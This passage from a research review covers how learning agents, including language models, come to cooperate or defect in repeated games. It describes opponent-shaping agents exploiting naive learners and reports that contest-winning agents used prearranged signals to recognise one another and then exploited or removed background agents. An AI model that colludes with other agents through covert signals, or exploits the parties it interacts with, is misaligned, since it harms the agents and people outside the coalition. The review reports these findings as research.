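A lone defector earned 4 in this prisoner's dilemma, so the gap of 3.86 means the shaper defected while the learner cooperated in at least 96 per cent of rounds. The learner could have earned at least 1 per round by always defecting. It may not have done so because it had almost stopped trying defection and so had few chances to discover that defecting earned more. The shaper had first cut its cooperation sharply, held it steady while the learner kept cooperating, and then reduced it further.

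The extra information in the prompt does not explain this result. When Segura and colleagues gave one of two ordinary learners the counts for the current episode, the pair still ended in mutual defection.

In Stag Hunt, nine of ten pairs of ordinary learners settled on hunting hare, which pays each player 1, and one pair settled on hunting stag, which pays each player 4. When one player was a shaper, both consistently ended up hunting stag. The shaper's task was easier than in a prisoner's dilemma because it only had to get the learner to expect cooperation.

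In the modified prisoner's dilemma, the shaper received 6 for mutual cooperation instead of 3. This was more than the 4 it could get by exploiting a cooperator, so its cooperation is not evidence of selfish reciprocity. The learner kept its original payoffs and still cooperated, although it could have received 4 by defecting. But a similar learner in the first experiment had kept cooperating for almost no reward, so the learner's cooperation does not show that the shaper would have punished a defection.

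Segura and colleagues also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs. The shaper would then do best to cooperate whatever the learner did, so the learner could defect without losing the shaper's cooperation.

The more recent *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 120 billion parameters to run teams of up to nine agents, all copies of the same model and all rewarded only for the team's result. It used collective-action games only as tests. Training did not make the agents uniformly more cooperative in these games, and cooperation varied with the incentives and with how the rules were enforced. Cooperation learned through shared rewards in one kind of task therefore did not reliably carry over to social dilemmas.

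### Starting policies, histories and small samples

A language model's starting policy can depend on the words that stand for the moves, unlike that of a small network with random weights. Segura and colleagues used different labels to make ordinary learners start out cooperating about 75, 50 or 25 per cent of the time. The shaper exploited all of them and earned between 3.95 and 3.99.

In Chicken, labels affected which of two ordinary learners gave way, even though the payoffs stayed the same. One player saw the outcome counts. It won in 80 per cent of runs with one set of labels, but lost in every run with different labels for its co-player.

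The starting policy also depends on a model's earlier training. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of seven models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In one game, a three-player prisoner's dilemma, each player could give up some of its own payoff to benefit the other two. With the most favourable payoffs and 40 past rounds in view, the original models cooperated 54 per cent of the time. This fell to 16 per cent after training on example answers, and to 12 per cent after further training on preferences or rewards. The original models cooperated almost as often when the benefit was less than half as large, so their choices may have been close to random.

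Experimenters must also decide how much of the history to include in the prompt. In Liu and colleagues' binary-choice games, showing 40 rounds instead of two reduced cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the original models, 8 points after training on examples and 11 points after the last stage of training. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports large differences between models. In one game, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation fell from 97 to 31 per cent when the history grew from two rounds to 40, while Gemma-3-12B's stayed at 100 per cent. None of the models in that study had trained on the games, and such training might remove the effect. But an agent that has learned to reciprocate in ten-round games may not do so with a much longer history in its prompt.

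Training language models takes a lot of computing, so the experiments have few runs. One Trust-and-Split run took about 48 hours on a high-end graphics processor. At that rate, eight runs take about 16 days. Six successes in eight runs are compatible with a true success rate from about 35 to 97 per cent. Segura and colleagues did five shaper runs in each of their games, and even five successes out of five are compatible with a true rate as low as 48 per cent.

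### Recalling tit-for-tat or learning to reciprocate

A language model's pretraining data probably describes tit-for-tat many times. If the model plays tit-for-tat after reinforcement learning, it may have learned from the rewards that reciprocity works, or reinforcement learning may have made it more likely to use a strategy it had already learned from text. Removing the game's name only partly helps to distinguish these explanations, because the model could still recognise the game from its standard payoffs.

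For comparison, Piche and colleagues instructed an untrained model to play tit-for-tat and explained what that meant in each game. The model roughly followed the strategy in the prisoner's dilemma but did not achieve robust cooperation in the two negotiation games. The trained agents' success in those games is therefore harder to explain by recall alone. They had at least learned to carry out a reciprocal strategy that the untrained model could not follow when told to.

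The simplest further test that could separate the two explanations is to compare how often the untrained model and the trained agent cooperate after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. If the untrained model already retaliates and forgives under neutral labels, training may only have strengthened an existing tendency.

Another test would give the players opposite labels, so that A means cooperating for one player and defecting for the other. An agent that copies its co-player's last letter would then answer cooperation with defection, while an agent that had learned to respond to the move's effect on its reward would cooperate in return.

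Researchers could also train agents in games where tit-for-tat no longer deters defection, such as one with the standard payoffs and only a 50 per cent chance of another round. Agents that respond to incentives should cooperate less in these games than in longer ones, while agents that repeat a remembered strategy should cooperate equally in both. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) gives a reason to expect a clear result. It found that untrained language models cooperated at high rates that barely changed with the chance of another round or the reward for cooperating. It also cites experiments by Kasberger and colleagues (2026) in which both factors affected Q-learners much as they affect people.

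Researchers can also study a model's written reasoning. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) had an untrained model play a prisoner's dilemma, without naming the game to it, against five fixed strategies. After each sentence of reasoning, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to its co-player following a given strategy, and the probability that the model would defect. In one game, the probability of defecting rose sharply once the model had identified its co-player as an unconditional cooperator. The same measurements on a trained agent could show whether it retaliates because its estimate of the co-player has changed or because it follows a fixed rule against every co-player.

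The most direct test would begin with a model whose pretraining data contained nothing about repeated games. This would rule out recall of tit-for-tat, but the model could still have learned a more general habit of returning favours from ordinary stories and conversations.

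## Unfamiliar partners and whether published results reproduce

Researchers usually test a new method by pairing an agent with a copy of itself, or with an independent learner like those it met in training. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) warns that researchers who test only this way may mistake adaptation to familiar partners for progress. Lee and colleagues paired nine methods with each other in the prisoner's dilemma and checked whether they could reproduce the methods' published results.

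### DUOS, a learned update rule

Lee and colleagues used the tournament to test their own method, Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping (DUOS). In DUOS, a neural network learns the rule for updating a policy from experience, which a person writes in most reinforcement learning.

After each match of 20 rounds, the network receives the agent's own payoffs and a summary of what happened after each possible outcome of the previous round. The summary covers how often each outcome arose, how often the co-player cooperated after it, and the agent's average reward and current probability of cooperating. The network then changes the agent's five cooperation probabilities. It never receives the co-player's policy, payoffs or learning rule.

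Each match can change the log-odds of a probability p, log(p/(1 − p)), by at most 1 in either direction. One match can therefore raise a probability of 0.5 to at most 0.73, and going from 0.5 to 0.99 takes at least five matches.

Training adjusts the network to raise the agent's reward over a lifetime of 100 matches, starting from a random policy. The training mixture is 40 per cent copies of the agent, 40 per cent independent learners, and 20 per cent agents that almost always cooperate or almost always defect. Later training adds exploiters trained against the current rule. Adding them lowered exploitability in Matching Pennies from 0.38 to 0.14, but the change in the prisoner's dilemma, from 0.11 to 0.08, was within the noise.

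When two copies of DUOS play each other in training, Lee and colleagues give each copy the average of their two rewards. This is a sensible way to find the rule that works best if everyone uses it, but a copy then gains nothing by exploiting the other. DUOS's cooperation with itself is therefore weak evidence that separately trained selfish agents would learn to cooperate.

### Nine methods in one tournament

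Each pair of methods played many lifetimes of 50 matches, with 20 rounds per match and the standard payoffs. The entrants had very different information about their co-players:

| Entrant | Information about the co-player |
|---|---|
| **DUOS** | Moves in the last match |
| **M-FOS-H, a version of M-FOS that reads past moves** | Moves in the last match |
| **SHAPER, COALA-PG** | Moves in every round so far |
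| **LOLA, POLA** | Moves and payoffs, with a model of the policy fitted to the moves |
| **M-FOS, independent learner** | Exact policy after each match |
| **Reciprocator** | Exact policy, payoffs and 2,048 practice matches per update |

The next table gives the average reward per round that the method on the left earns against the method at the top. The last column averages over all eight co-players, including the three not shown.

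| | M-FOS | SHAPER | LOLA | POLA | Independent | DUOS | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **M-FOS** | – | 1.42 | 1.66 | 1.43 | 3.88 | 2.00 | 1.91 |
| **SHAPER** | 1.35 | – | 1.92 | 1.61 | 3.53 | 2.13 | 1.94 |
| **LOLA** | 1.53 | 1.77 | – | 1.34 | 2.90 | 2.76 | 1.96 |
| **POLA** | 1.36 | 1.59 | 1.39 | – | 3.75 | 1.48 | 1.79 |
| **Independent** | 1.08 | 1.57 | 2.60 | 1.26 | – | 0.90 | 1.64 |
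| **DUOS** | 1.73 | 1.93 | 2.58 | 1.28 | 3.96 | – | 2.18 |

Most pairs of shaping methods did badly. M-FOS and SHAPER earned 1.42 and 1.35 per round against each other, a joint reward of 2.77. Mutual defection gives a joint reward of 2 and any other outcome gives at least 5, so both must have defected in at least about 74 per cent of rounds. LOLA and POLA did no better, earning 1.34 and 1.39. The clearest exception was DUOS and LOLA, which earned 2.58 and 2.76.

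One likely reason is that M-FOS and SHAPER had trained only against independent learners, which are easier to exploit than other shaping agents. LOLA and POLA wrongly treat each other as independent learners. They also start from random policies and learn during the scored rounds, so slow learning may explain part of their result.

DUOS had the highest average reward, 2.18, although it earned less than its co-player in six of its eight pairings. The score is an agent's own average reward, so an agent that earns 3 alongside a partner that also earns 3 scores higher than one that beats its partner 2.10 to 1.30.

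Part of DUOS's lead came from exploiting the independent learner. When the two played each other, DUOS earned 3.96 per round and the learner earned 0.90, which is less than it would have earned by always defecting. Without the independent learner in the tournament, DUOS would still come first, but its lead over LOLA would fall from 0.22 to 0.10.

Games between copies did not count towards the score. Two copies of DUOS both cooperated in 93.4 per cent of rounds over a lifetime and 99.8 per cent of the final rounds. But DUOS earned less than 2 per round with most unfamiliar shaping methods, so its cooperation with itself did not carry over to them.

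DUOS came second in Matching Pennies, third in Chicken and the Coin Game, and fifth in Stag Hunt. It had the highest average rescaled score, but only four methods were tested on all five games. In the Coin Game, its learned rule was almost identical to an ordinary policy-gradient update, so the agent was not shaping its co-players.

### Which published results reproduced

Lee and colleagues checked their versions of the methods against published results where they could. They set the pass marks beforehand, apart from one follow-up test of COALA-PG. The main results for matrix games were:

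| Method | Result to reproduce | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **LOLA** | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, with exact gradients | Matched (−1.04, published −1.06) |
| **POLA** | Results of the original code | Matched |
| **M-FOS** | Exploitation of an independent learner in the prisoner's dilemma | Passed |
| **SHAPER** | Shaping in the prisoner's dilemma | 1 of 3 runs passed |
| **COALA-PG** | Shaping of independent learners | Passed |
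| **COALA-PG** | Training against a mixture | Failed |
| **Reciprocator** | Shaping in the prisoner's dilemma | 0 of 8 with the published formula, 8 of 8 with the released code |
| **LOQA** | Published policy in the prisoner's dilemma | 1 of 3 with the paper's settings, 0 of 3 with the released code's |
| **Advantage Alignment** | Published policy in the prisoner's dilemma | 0 of 6 |

Lee and colleagues left LOQA and Advantage Alignment out of the tournament because both methods failed their checks. Advantage Alignment was harder to check because its designers released no code for the prisoner's dilemma experiment and their paper does not give the payoffs. Lee and colleagues made three attempts with the payoffs used for LOLA and three with every payoff raised by 1.5. They built their version on LOQA's code, so the two methods may have failed for the same reason.

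With so few runs, the true success rates are very uncertain. One success in three runs is compatible with a rate from about 1 to 91 per cent. Zero successes in six runs is compatible with a rate as high as 46 per cent, assuming the chance of success was the same with both sets of payoffs.

The checks on these two methods also covered only the prisoner's dilemma, while much of the published evidence for them comes from other games. An adapted form of Advantage Alignment worked in most of Piche and colleagues' negotiation runs with language models. The failures in the checks are good reason to doubt the published prisoner's dilemma results, but they don't show that either method fails in other games.

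The failed COALA-PG check tested the claim that training against a mixture of independent and anticipatory learners leads to cooperation. Lee and colleagues' version scored 0.035 on a measure of how much of the published effect it recovered, with 0.5 needed to pass. A follow-up test with the original number of optimisation steps also failed. COALA-PG has no released code, so a mistake in the reconstruction could explain these failures. Weis and colleagues' later result is not an independent replication, since it comes from the same research group as COALA-PG and uses a different mixture.

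The Reciprocator's Coin Game check was uninformative because a control pair also met the passing threshold. In the original paper, the effect takes about 25 episodes to appear, but the tournament's Coin Game lifetimes had only 16.

Several papers give settings that differ from those in their released code. In Matching Pennies, M-FOS earned 0.134 per round with the learning rate in the paper and 0.194 with the released script's rate, which is ten times higher. The published figure is 0.20. A researcher working only from the papers would have concluded that M-FOS earned a third less than reported and that the Reciprocator did not work.

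Reproducing a result also does not guarantee that the method will work under different conditions. LOLA matched its published score when it could calculate exact gradients from its co-player's true policy. In the tournament, it had to estimate that policy from observed moves, and its self-play score was less than halfway from the lowest score in the field to DUOS's.

Independent work supports the original LOLA result. Stastny and colleagues ran the official code, with small changes to make it more stable, and found that LOLA agents from separate training runs all cooperated with each other in the prisoner's dilemma.

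Lee and colleagues' results need the same scrutiny. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed, and it ranks their own method, DUOS, first. They trained DUOS on 20-round matches like those in the tournament, while some of the other methods were designed for different formats. In the matrix games, DUOS had five training runs and SHAPER had three.

However, they also report results that do not favour DUOS, including its fifth place in Stag Hunt and the slightly higher self-play score of M-FOS agents trained with the curriculum. Excluding methods could have improved DUOS's ranking, but the comparison still included M-FOS and SHAPER, the other two strongest methods across all five games.

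### The Melting Pot contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports on a 2023 competition that tested agents with unfamiliar partners in larger groups. Teams could submit learned or hand-written policies for four environments. Two were Clean Up and Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena. The others were Allelopathic Harvest, in which 16 agents plant and eat berries of different colours, and Territory: Rooms, in which nine agents claim walls and can permanently remove each other.

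Teams could practise on 22 public scenarios with different background agents. In Clean Up, some never cleaned, and some cleaned only if they saw others cleaning. In the prisoner's dilemma, some cooperated until a co-player had defected once, twice or three times, then always defected. The final test used 51 new scenarios, and teams were ranked by the average reward of their submitted agents alone.

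Eight of the 23 teams in the final scored higher than the best baseline method. But the winning team wrote a separate policy by hand for each environment, and other successful teams used reinforcement learning with modified rewards, training on the group's total reward, or imitation of other agents. Their scores are therefore weak evidence of whether agents that pursue only their own reward learn to reciprocate.

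The winner's agents used prearranged signals to recognise each other. According to the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, in Clean Up they did this by lining up along a wall at the start, and the two closest to the water then started cleaning. In one scenario, agents that had recognised each other got a reciprocating background agent to clean, then switched to eating apples while it cleaned. In Territory: Rooms, the winner's agents fired a beam in a set pattern and treated any neighbour that did not as a stranger.

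Such signals helped the submitted agents cooperate with each other, but often at the expense of the background agents. In one game, two submitted agents removed the only background agent and then shared the territory. Trivedi and colleagues found that high-scoring teams often left the background agents with low rewards, especially when the policies were hand-written. They concluded that future contests should also measure the effect on background agents, and should score each environment separately so that a team cannot win by excelling in only a few.

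In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used the contest results to estimate each submission's cooperative abilities. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the skills it required, and this analysis used seven of the labels, including reciprocity and forgiveness. The model gives each submission an ability θ for each skill and a base rate ρ for skills that a scenario does not require. The expected score is the product of seven numbers, with θ for each required skill and ρ for each of the others.

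The highest-scoring submissions had high base rates, meaning they did especially well where the scenario required none of these skills. Some lower-scoring submissions had higher estimates for reciprocity.

The finding about reciprocity is harder to interpret because the estimate depends on the base rate. Suppose two submissions both score 0.3 in a scenario that requires only reciprocity, but one has a base rate of 0.95 and the other 0.85. Their reciprocity estimates are 0.3/0.95⁶ = 0.41 and 0.3/0.85⁶ = 0.80. The weaker submission gets the higher estimate because its performance fell less when reciprocity was required, even though it did no better in that scenario. Tešić and colleagues also caution that only a few scenarios required some of the skills, so the estimates for those skills are uncertain.

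*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025), the organisers' account of a successor contest for language-model agents, likewise reports that few agents did well across different environments and partners.

### When cooperative agents disagree about fairness

Agents can also fail with unfamiliar partners when both are willing to cooperate, as in Stastny and colleagues' bargaining game. With the two options labelled B and S, and a shared coin toss as a third possible agreement, the outcomes are:

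| Outcome | Player 1 | Player 2 | Total | Lower reward | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both choose B** | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| **Both choose S** | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| **Both follow a shared coin toss** | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| **They choose differently** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total reward favours B, and the lower of the two rewards favours S. A third standard of fairness, the product of the two average rewards, favours the coin toss.

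Suppose player 1 learned to maximise the total and player 2 learned to protect the worse-off player. Each punishes a departure from its own standard by refusing the other's option. In the first round, player 1 chooses B and player 2 chooses S, so both get 0. Each sees the other's choice as a defection and punishes it by repeating its own choice, so both get 0 again. This continues unless one gives way, even though either agreement would be better for both. Each policy would have worked with a copy of itself, so self-play would not have revealed the problem.

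A player may have good reason to hold out for a while. At a discount factor of 0.9, permanent agreement on B is worth 40 to player 1, and permanent agreement on S is worth 20. After six rounds of deadlock, winning B would still be worth 40 × 0.9⁶ = 21.3, compared with 20 for conceding at the start. For player 2, winning S after six rounds would be worth 10.6, compared with 10 for conceding at the start. Each is therefore willing to wait six rounds if it expects the other to give in then. If both wait that long, they lose 47 per cent of the value of their eventual agreement.

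Stastny and colleagues found that LOLA agents could end up in this position without being given any standard of fairness. Different training runs settled on different options, so agents from separate runs often failed to agree, although LOLA agents had cooperated across runs in the prisoner's dilemma.

The researchers also tested a version of amTFT that punishes by minimising its co-player's reward in the unequal Coin Game, where the players must act together to collect some coins and one of them benefits more from those coins. On a scale where 0 is complete failure and 1 is the best result by one of the two standards, pairs that shared a standard scored 0.82 or 0.95. Pairs with conflicting standards scored 0.12. When the players swapped standards, the score was 0.92, probably because each player's standard now favoured the other. Letting one player in the conflicting pair accept either standard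 raised the score to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which player was flexible.

The bargaining game shows why such flexibility makes an agent easier to exploit. Suppose that neither player's policy can be exploited. Player 1 can then earn at most 2 against player 2's policy, which is its payoff from agreeing on S, and player 2 can earn at most 1 against player 1's policy, which is its payoff from agreeing on B. Their total is therefore at most 3 when these policies meet, less than under either agreement. To do better with partners that hold a different standard, a player must be willing to concede more, which makes it exploitable.

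Lee and colleagues' results in Chicken show the same trade-off. With a rule trained in the prisoner's dilemma, DUOS did not swerve for M-FOS, and repeated crashes left it with only 0.11 per round. Switching to a rule trained in Chicken made it swerve and earn 0.98, but raised its exploitability from 0.02 to 0.89. The switch also raised its average score in the tournament without SHAPER from 1.81 to 2.11, but it fell from first place to third because its swerving raised its rivals' scores even more.

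## Why cooperation is reached more reliably in some settings

Most of the experiments described so far differ in several ways, so comparing two of them rarely shows which difference mattered. A few studies of simple games change one condition at a time.

### Payoffs and patience

Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, trained pairs of Q-learners in twelve versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each learner had its own Q-table and a memory of one round. In every version, a lone defector got 50, a lone cooperator 12, and two defectors 25 each. The versions differed in the reward for mutual cooperation, which was 32, 40 or 48, and in the discount factor, which ranged from 0.5 to 0.95.

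The learners explored less and less over time. Once their policies had stopped changing, the researchers measured how often they cooperated over 1,000 rounds. They compared the results with laboratory experiments in which people played the same games. The table gives the percentage of cooperative moves, first for Q-learners and then for people:

| Discount factor | Reward of 32 | Reward of 40 | Reward of 48 |
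|---|---|---|---|
| **0.50** | 0, 8 | 0, 21 | 3, 45 |
| **0.75** | 0, 19 | 0.4, 60 | 31, 68 |
| **0.90** | 9, 36 | 39, 80 | 66, 89 |
| **0.95** | 38, 52 | 55, 83 | 60, 88 |

People cooperated more in every version, though the comparison is not exact because the human figures include rounds in which people were still learning and because people changed partners between games.

Grim trigger is an equilibrium in every version except the one with a reward of 32 and a discount factor of 0.5. Yet the Q-learners hardly ever cooperated in several of the others. Their behaviour depends more on how risky it is to cooperate first. Suppose that the reward is 40, the discount factor is 0.75, and a player must choose between grim trigger and always defecting. Its returns are:

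| | Co-player plays grim trigger | Co-player always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger** | 160 | 87 |
| **Always defect** | 125 | 100 |

Grim trigger is the better choice only if the co-player is at least 27 per cent likely to play it too. This required probability differs between versions, and the Q-learners cooperated more often where it was lower. They cooperated in at most 3 per cent of rounds where it was 27 per cent or higher, in 31 to 39 per cent where it was between 9 and 16 per cent, and in 55 to 66 per cent where it was 6 per cent or lower.

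Even with the best payoffs, many Q-learners did not learn to cooperate steadily. With a reward of 48 and a discount factor of 0.95, 64 per cent of them learned lose-shift, which makes two players alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. People mostly used grim trigger and tit-for-tat.

More exploration helped only where the incentives were already strong. Kasberger and colleagues raised the expected number of times a learner randomly tried each move in each situation from 20 to 1,000. At a discount factor of 0.95, cooperation rose from 55 to 85 per cent with a reward of 40, but fell from 38 to 8 per cent with a reward of 32. With the lower reward, 92 per cent of the learners always defected. Kasberger and colleagues describe Pavlov as an equilibrium there, but that would require a discount factor of at least (50 − 32)/(32 − 25) = 2.6, and discount factors cannot exceed 1.

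The same conditions seem to matter for people. Maximilian Schaefer's *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) reports that people cooperated at high rates in all the laboratory games that were favourable to cooperation according to two measures, one of them based on simulated Q-learners.

### Random fluctuations in learning

A Q-learner's estimates depend on the chance outcomes of recent rounds, so they fluctuate even when neither player changes its policy. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, found that these fluctuations doubled the final rate of cooperation, to as much as 80 per cent. A heavy weight on future rewards, little exploration and a small learning rate also favoured cooperation. However, the settings that made cooperation most likely could also make it slow to emerge.

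Kasberger and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this finding about the learning rate. In their four most favourable versions, about 70 per cent of learners always defected at the smallest learning rate, 0.05, compared with about 20 per cent at higher rates. This is probably because the learners stopped exploring before they had corrected their initial estimates, which were far too low. Twenty updates correct only 64 per cent of an error at a rate of 0.05, compared with 96 per cent at 0.15.

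Some economists argue that cooperation between Q-learners is a side effect of gradually reducing exploration to zero. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, therefore kept the exploration rate constant. Their learners never settle permanently, so the researchers measured how much time the learners spent in each pair of policies.

Their explanation is that learners leave a policy when a random fluctuation makes the worse move look better. This is less likely if the difference in value between the two moves is large. In Kasberger and colleagues' game, ignoring exploration, a player facing an always-defector loses 25 − 12 = 13 by cooperating once. A Pavlov player facing another Pavlov player loses the following by defecting once:

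γ(R − 25) − (50 − R)

where R is the reward for mutual cooperation. At γ = 0.95, this is 19.9 for a reward of 48, so Pavlov should be more stable than mutual defection. For a reward of 40 it is only 4.3, so mutual defection should be more stable.

Meylahn and Schäfer used a comparison of this kind to predict whether cooperative policies would dominate in their simulations. The predictions scored between 0.85 and 0.95 on an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect. Meylahn and Schäfer proved that learners with a small enough learning rate can keep moving among a large set of policies, but their rule for predicting which policies the learners spend the most time using is a heuristic.

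### Competition between learning rules

A learning rule that leads to mutual defection could lose out to one that does better. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, using memory-one policies in a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one player defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1.

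Each learner repeatedly considers a small random change to its policy. A selfish learner accepts the change if it raises its own payoff. A learner using the alternative rule, fairness-mediated team learning, usually accepts a change that raises the players' total payoff when their payoffs are similar, and one that narrows the gap between their payoffs when they are not.

Of 100,000 pairs of selfish learners with random starting policies, only about 6 per cent ended in mutual cooperation. When one player used the fairness rule instead, most pairs cooperated. Even when both players started by always defecting, the fairness learner began to cooperate occasionally to raise the total payoff. It then found policies that made cooperation the selfish learner's best response.

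McAvoy and colleagues next let the two rules compete in a population where the more successful rule spread. Selfish learning won if players had fewer than about 20 chances to change their policies. After about 60 chances, the fairness rule could take over even if only a few players used it at first. The rule had to pursue both fairness and a high total payoff, because learners that pursued only the total were exploited and those that pursued only fairness got equal but low payoffs.

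The fairness rule changes what the agent maximises and requires it to know its co-player's payoff, so results obtained with the rule are not evidence that selfish agents learn to reciprocate. The rule may help explain why people cooperate more than Q-learners. McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people unknowingly played against computer programs. Cooperation rose from 31 to 85 per cent against a generous program but stayed at about 33 per cent against an extortionate one, although full cooperation would have earned people the most in both cases.

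Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2025), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, kept all learners selfish and varied how strongly they responded to payoffs. At each step, one player compares its current move with the alternative, given the co-player's current move. It switches with probability

1/(1 + exp(−β × payoff gain))

A player with β = 0 switches at random half the time, while one with a very high β nearly always chooses the better move. Over a longer period, players with higher average payoffs pass their β on to more offspring.

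In most prisoner's dilemmas, β kept rising because the more responsive player defected more and earned more than its co-player. Average payoffs fell as a result. This differs from McAvoy and colleagues' result because these learners choose a single move rather than a policy that responds to the co-player. They can get better at pursuing their own payoff but cannot change their goal or learn to reciprocate.

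### Temptation, coordination and brinkmanship

Couto and colleagues' model also shows why selfish learners fail differently in the prisoner's dilemma, Stag Hunt and Chicken. The payoffs below are 1 each for mutual cooperation and 0 each for mutual defection in every game. If only one player defects, the cooperator and defector get −0.5 and 2 in the prisoner's dilemma, −0.5 and 0.8 in Stag Hunt, and 0.1 and 1.5 in Chicken. For two equally responsive players, their formula gives these long-run shares of outcomes:

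| Game | Responsiveness β | Both cooperate | One defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 2 | 3% | 41% | 56% |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 10 | 0% | 1% | 99% |
| **Stag Hunt** | 2 | 24% | 32% | 44% |
| **Stag Hunt** | 10 | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| **Chicken** | 2 | 12% | 63% | 26% |
| **Chicken** | 10 | 0% | 84% | 15% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the temptation to defect works against cooperation, so mutual defection becomes more common as players learn to respond better to payoffs.

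In Stag Hunt the problem is coordination, because nobody gains by defecting against a cooperator. With these payoffs, defecting is safer if the co-player is equally likely to cooperate or defect. If a lone cooperator got −0.2 and a lone defector 0.5, cooperating would be safer, and at β = 10 both players would cooperate 94 per cent of the time. McAvoy and colleagues' fairness learners could also get stuck in mutual defection in Stag Hunt, because neither could raise the total payoff by changing its policy alone.

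Chicken leads to brinkmanship, in which each player tries to make the other give way. Responsive players usually avoid the worst outcome, but one gets much more than the other. A less responsive player can gain an advantage over a more responsive one. With these payoffs, a lone cooperator with β = 2 switches to defection 45 per cent of the time it considers switching, although this lowers its payoff from 0.1 to 0. A more responsive co-player then tends to give way. In Couto and colleagues' simulations, β stopped rising at about 5.6.

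Reciprocity can also turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem. In Kasberger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, the choice between grim trigger and always defecting has the payoff structure of Stag Hunt, so even when reciprocity can deter defection, the players still have to coordinate on using it. If they can cooperate on different terms, they may also hold out for the terms they prefer, as in Chicken.

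### The cases compared

The next table compares the main cases. Where nobody tested exact copies, the column for copies gives results for agents of the same kind that trained together. "Altered rewards" means some agents trained on something other than their own reward in the game.

| Case | Players | What agents observe | Memory | Training partners | Altered rewards | With copies | With strangers |
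|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Q-learners, shared table** | 2 | Moves | One round | Itself | No | Can learn Pavlov | Not tested |
| **Q-learners, separate tables** | 2 | Moves | One to three rounds | One learner | No | 0 to 100% cooperation | Not tested |
| **Q-learners without memory** | 2 | Own reward | None | One learner | No | Cycles of cooperation | Not tested |
| **Selfish memory-one learners** | 2 | Payoff of each policy | One round | One learner | No | About 6% of pairs cooperate | Mostly cooperate with fairness learners |
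| **Deep Q-learners in Gathering** | 2 | Current view | None | One learner | No | Aggressive when apples are scarce | Aggressive agents exploit peaceful ones |
| **amTFT** | 2 | Moves and rewards | Total gain from defections | Copy | Yes | Cooperates | Limits losses to selfish agents |
| **Imitators** | 2 or 5 | Moves and situations | Recent actions | Selfish learner | Yes | Not tested | Not tested |
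| **LOLA** | 2 | Policy and rewards | One round | Copy | No | Cooperates | Cooperates across runs, but not with POLA |
| **M-FOS with curriculum** | 2 | Policies | Whole lifetime | Independent learners, then M-FOS | No | Cooperates | Not tested |
| **COALA-PG with mixture** | 2 | Moves | Whole lifetime | Independent learners and COALA-PG | No | Cooperates, but one replication failed | Not tested |
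| **A2C and PPI with mixture** | 2 | Moves | Whole game | Learners and random policies | No | Cooperate | Not tested |
| **DUOS** | 2 | Moves and own payoffs | Last match | Copies, learners and fixed policies | Yes | Cooperates | Poor results with most shaping methods |
| **RUSP** | 2 to 5 | Moves and noisy preferences | Earlier rounds | Agents with varied motives | Yes | Cooperates | Defects more against defectors |
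| **Partner choice** | 20 to 50 | Others' last moves | Last known moves | Whole population | No | Mostly cooperates | Not tested |
| **Language models with Advantage Alignment** | 2 | Moves, messages and rewards | Whole game | Current and earlier versions | No | 6 of 8 runs cooperate in each negotiation game | Resist greedy agents |

Agents with unaltered rewards and separate policies cooperated most reliably when they also had very favourable payoffs, information about the co-player's rewards or policy, varied training partners, or a choice of partner. The cases differ in other ways too, so these advantages may not be the cause. In many cases, the agents were not tested with unfamiliar partners, so cooperation with familiar partners may be overrepresented.

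### Which explanations have the best support

The eight explanations below run from the best supported to the least.

**Agents cooperate more reliably when cooperation is an equilibrium.** Theorems give the discount factor each policy requires, and Kasberger and colleagues' controlled comparison shows that stronger incentives usually lead to more cooperation. But an equilibrium does not guarantee cooperation, as their learners showed with a reward of 40 and a discount factor of 0.75. It is not strictly necessary either, since Banchio and Mantegazza's memoryless learners cooperated part of the time when mutual defection was the only equilibrium, though only if the reward for mutual cooperation was high.

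**Cooperation is more reliable when training partners vary.** Controlled comparisons support this, since A2C and PPI agents stopped cooperating when researchers removed the random partners. Changing partners seems to help only if they behave differently from one another. When Kasberger and colleagues rotated partners within groups of ten Q-learners, cooperation stayed below 10 per cent in ten of the twelve versions. Restarting the game with the same partner made little difference. The larger groups also trained for longer, which may explain part of the fall in cooperation.

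**Agents can tell who defected.** In the partner-choice experiments, adding observers greatly increased cooperation. This was a controlled comparison, but observers also helped agents find new partners, which may explain part of the increase. In a similar experiment, cooperation fell when agents could identify each other as well as see each other's last moves. For shared resources such as the river in Clean Up, the only evidence is a pattern across studies.

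**The starting policy favours cooperation.** Bertrand and colleagues proved that initial estimates can determine whether Q-learners leave mutual defection. McAvoy and colleagues' simulations support this, since two selfish learners that started by always defecting never left mutual defection. However, Kasberger and colleagues tried five other sets of starting estimates and found broadly the same strategies. COALA-PG agents learned to cooperate even though they defected almost constantly at the start, so agents can overcome a bad start with suitable training partners.

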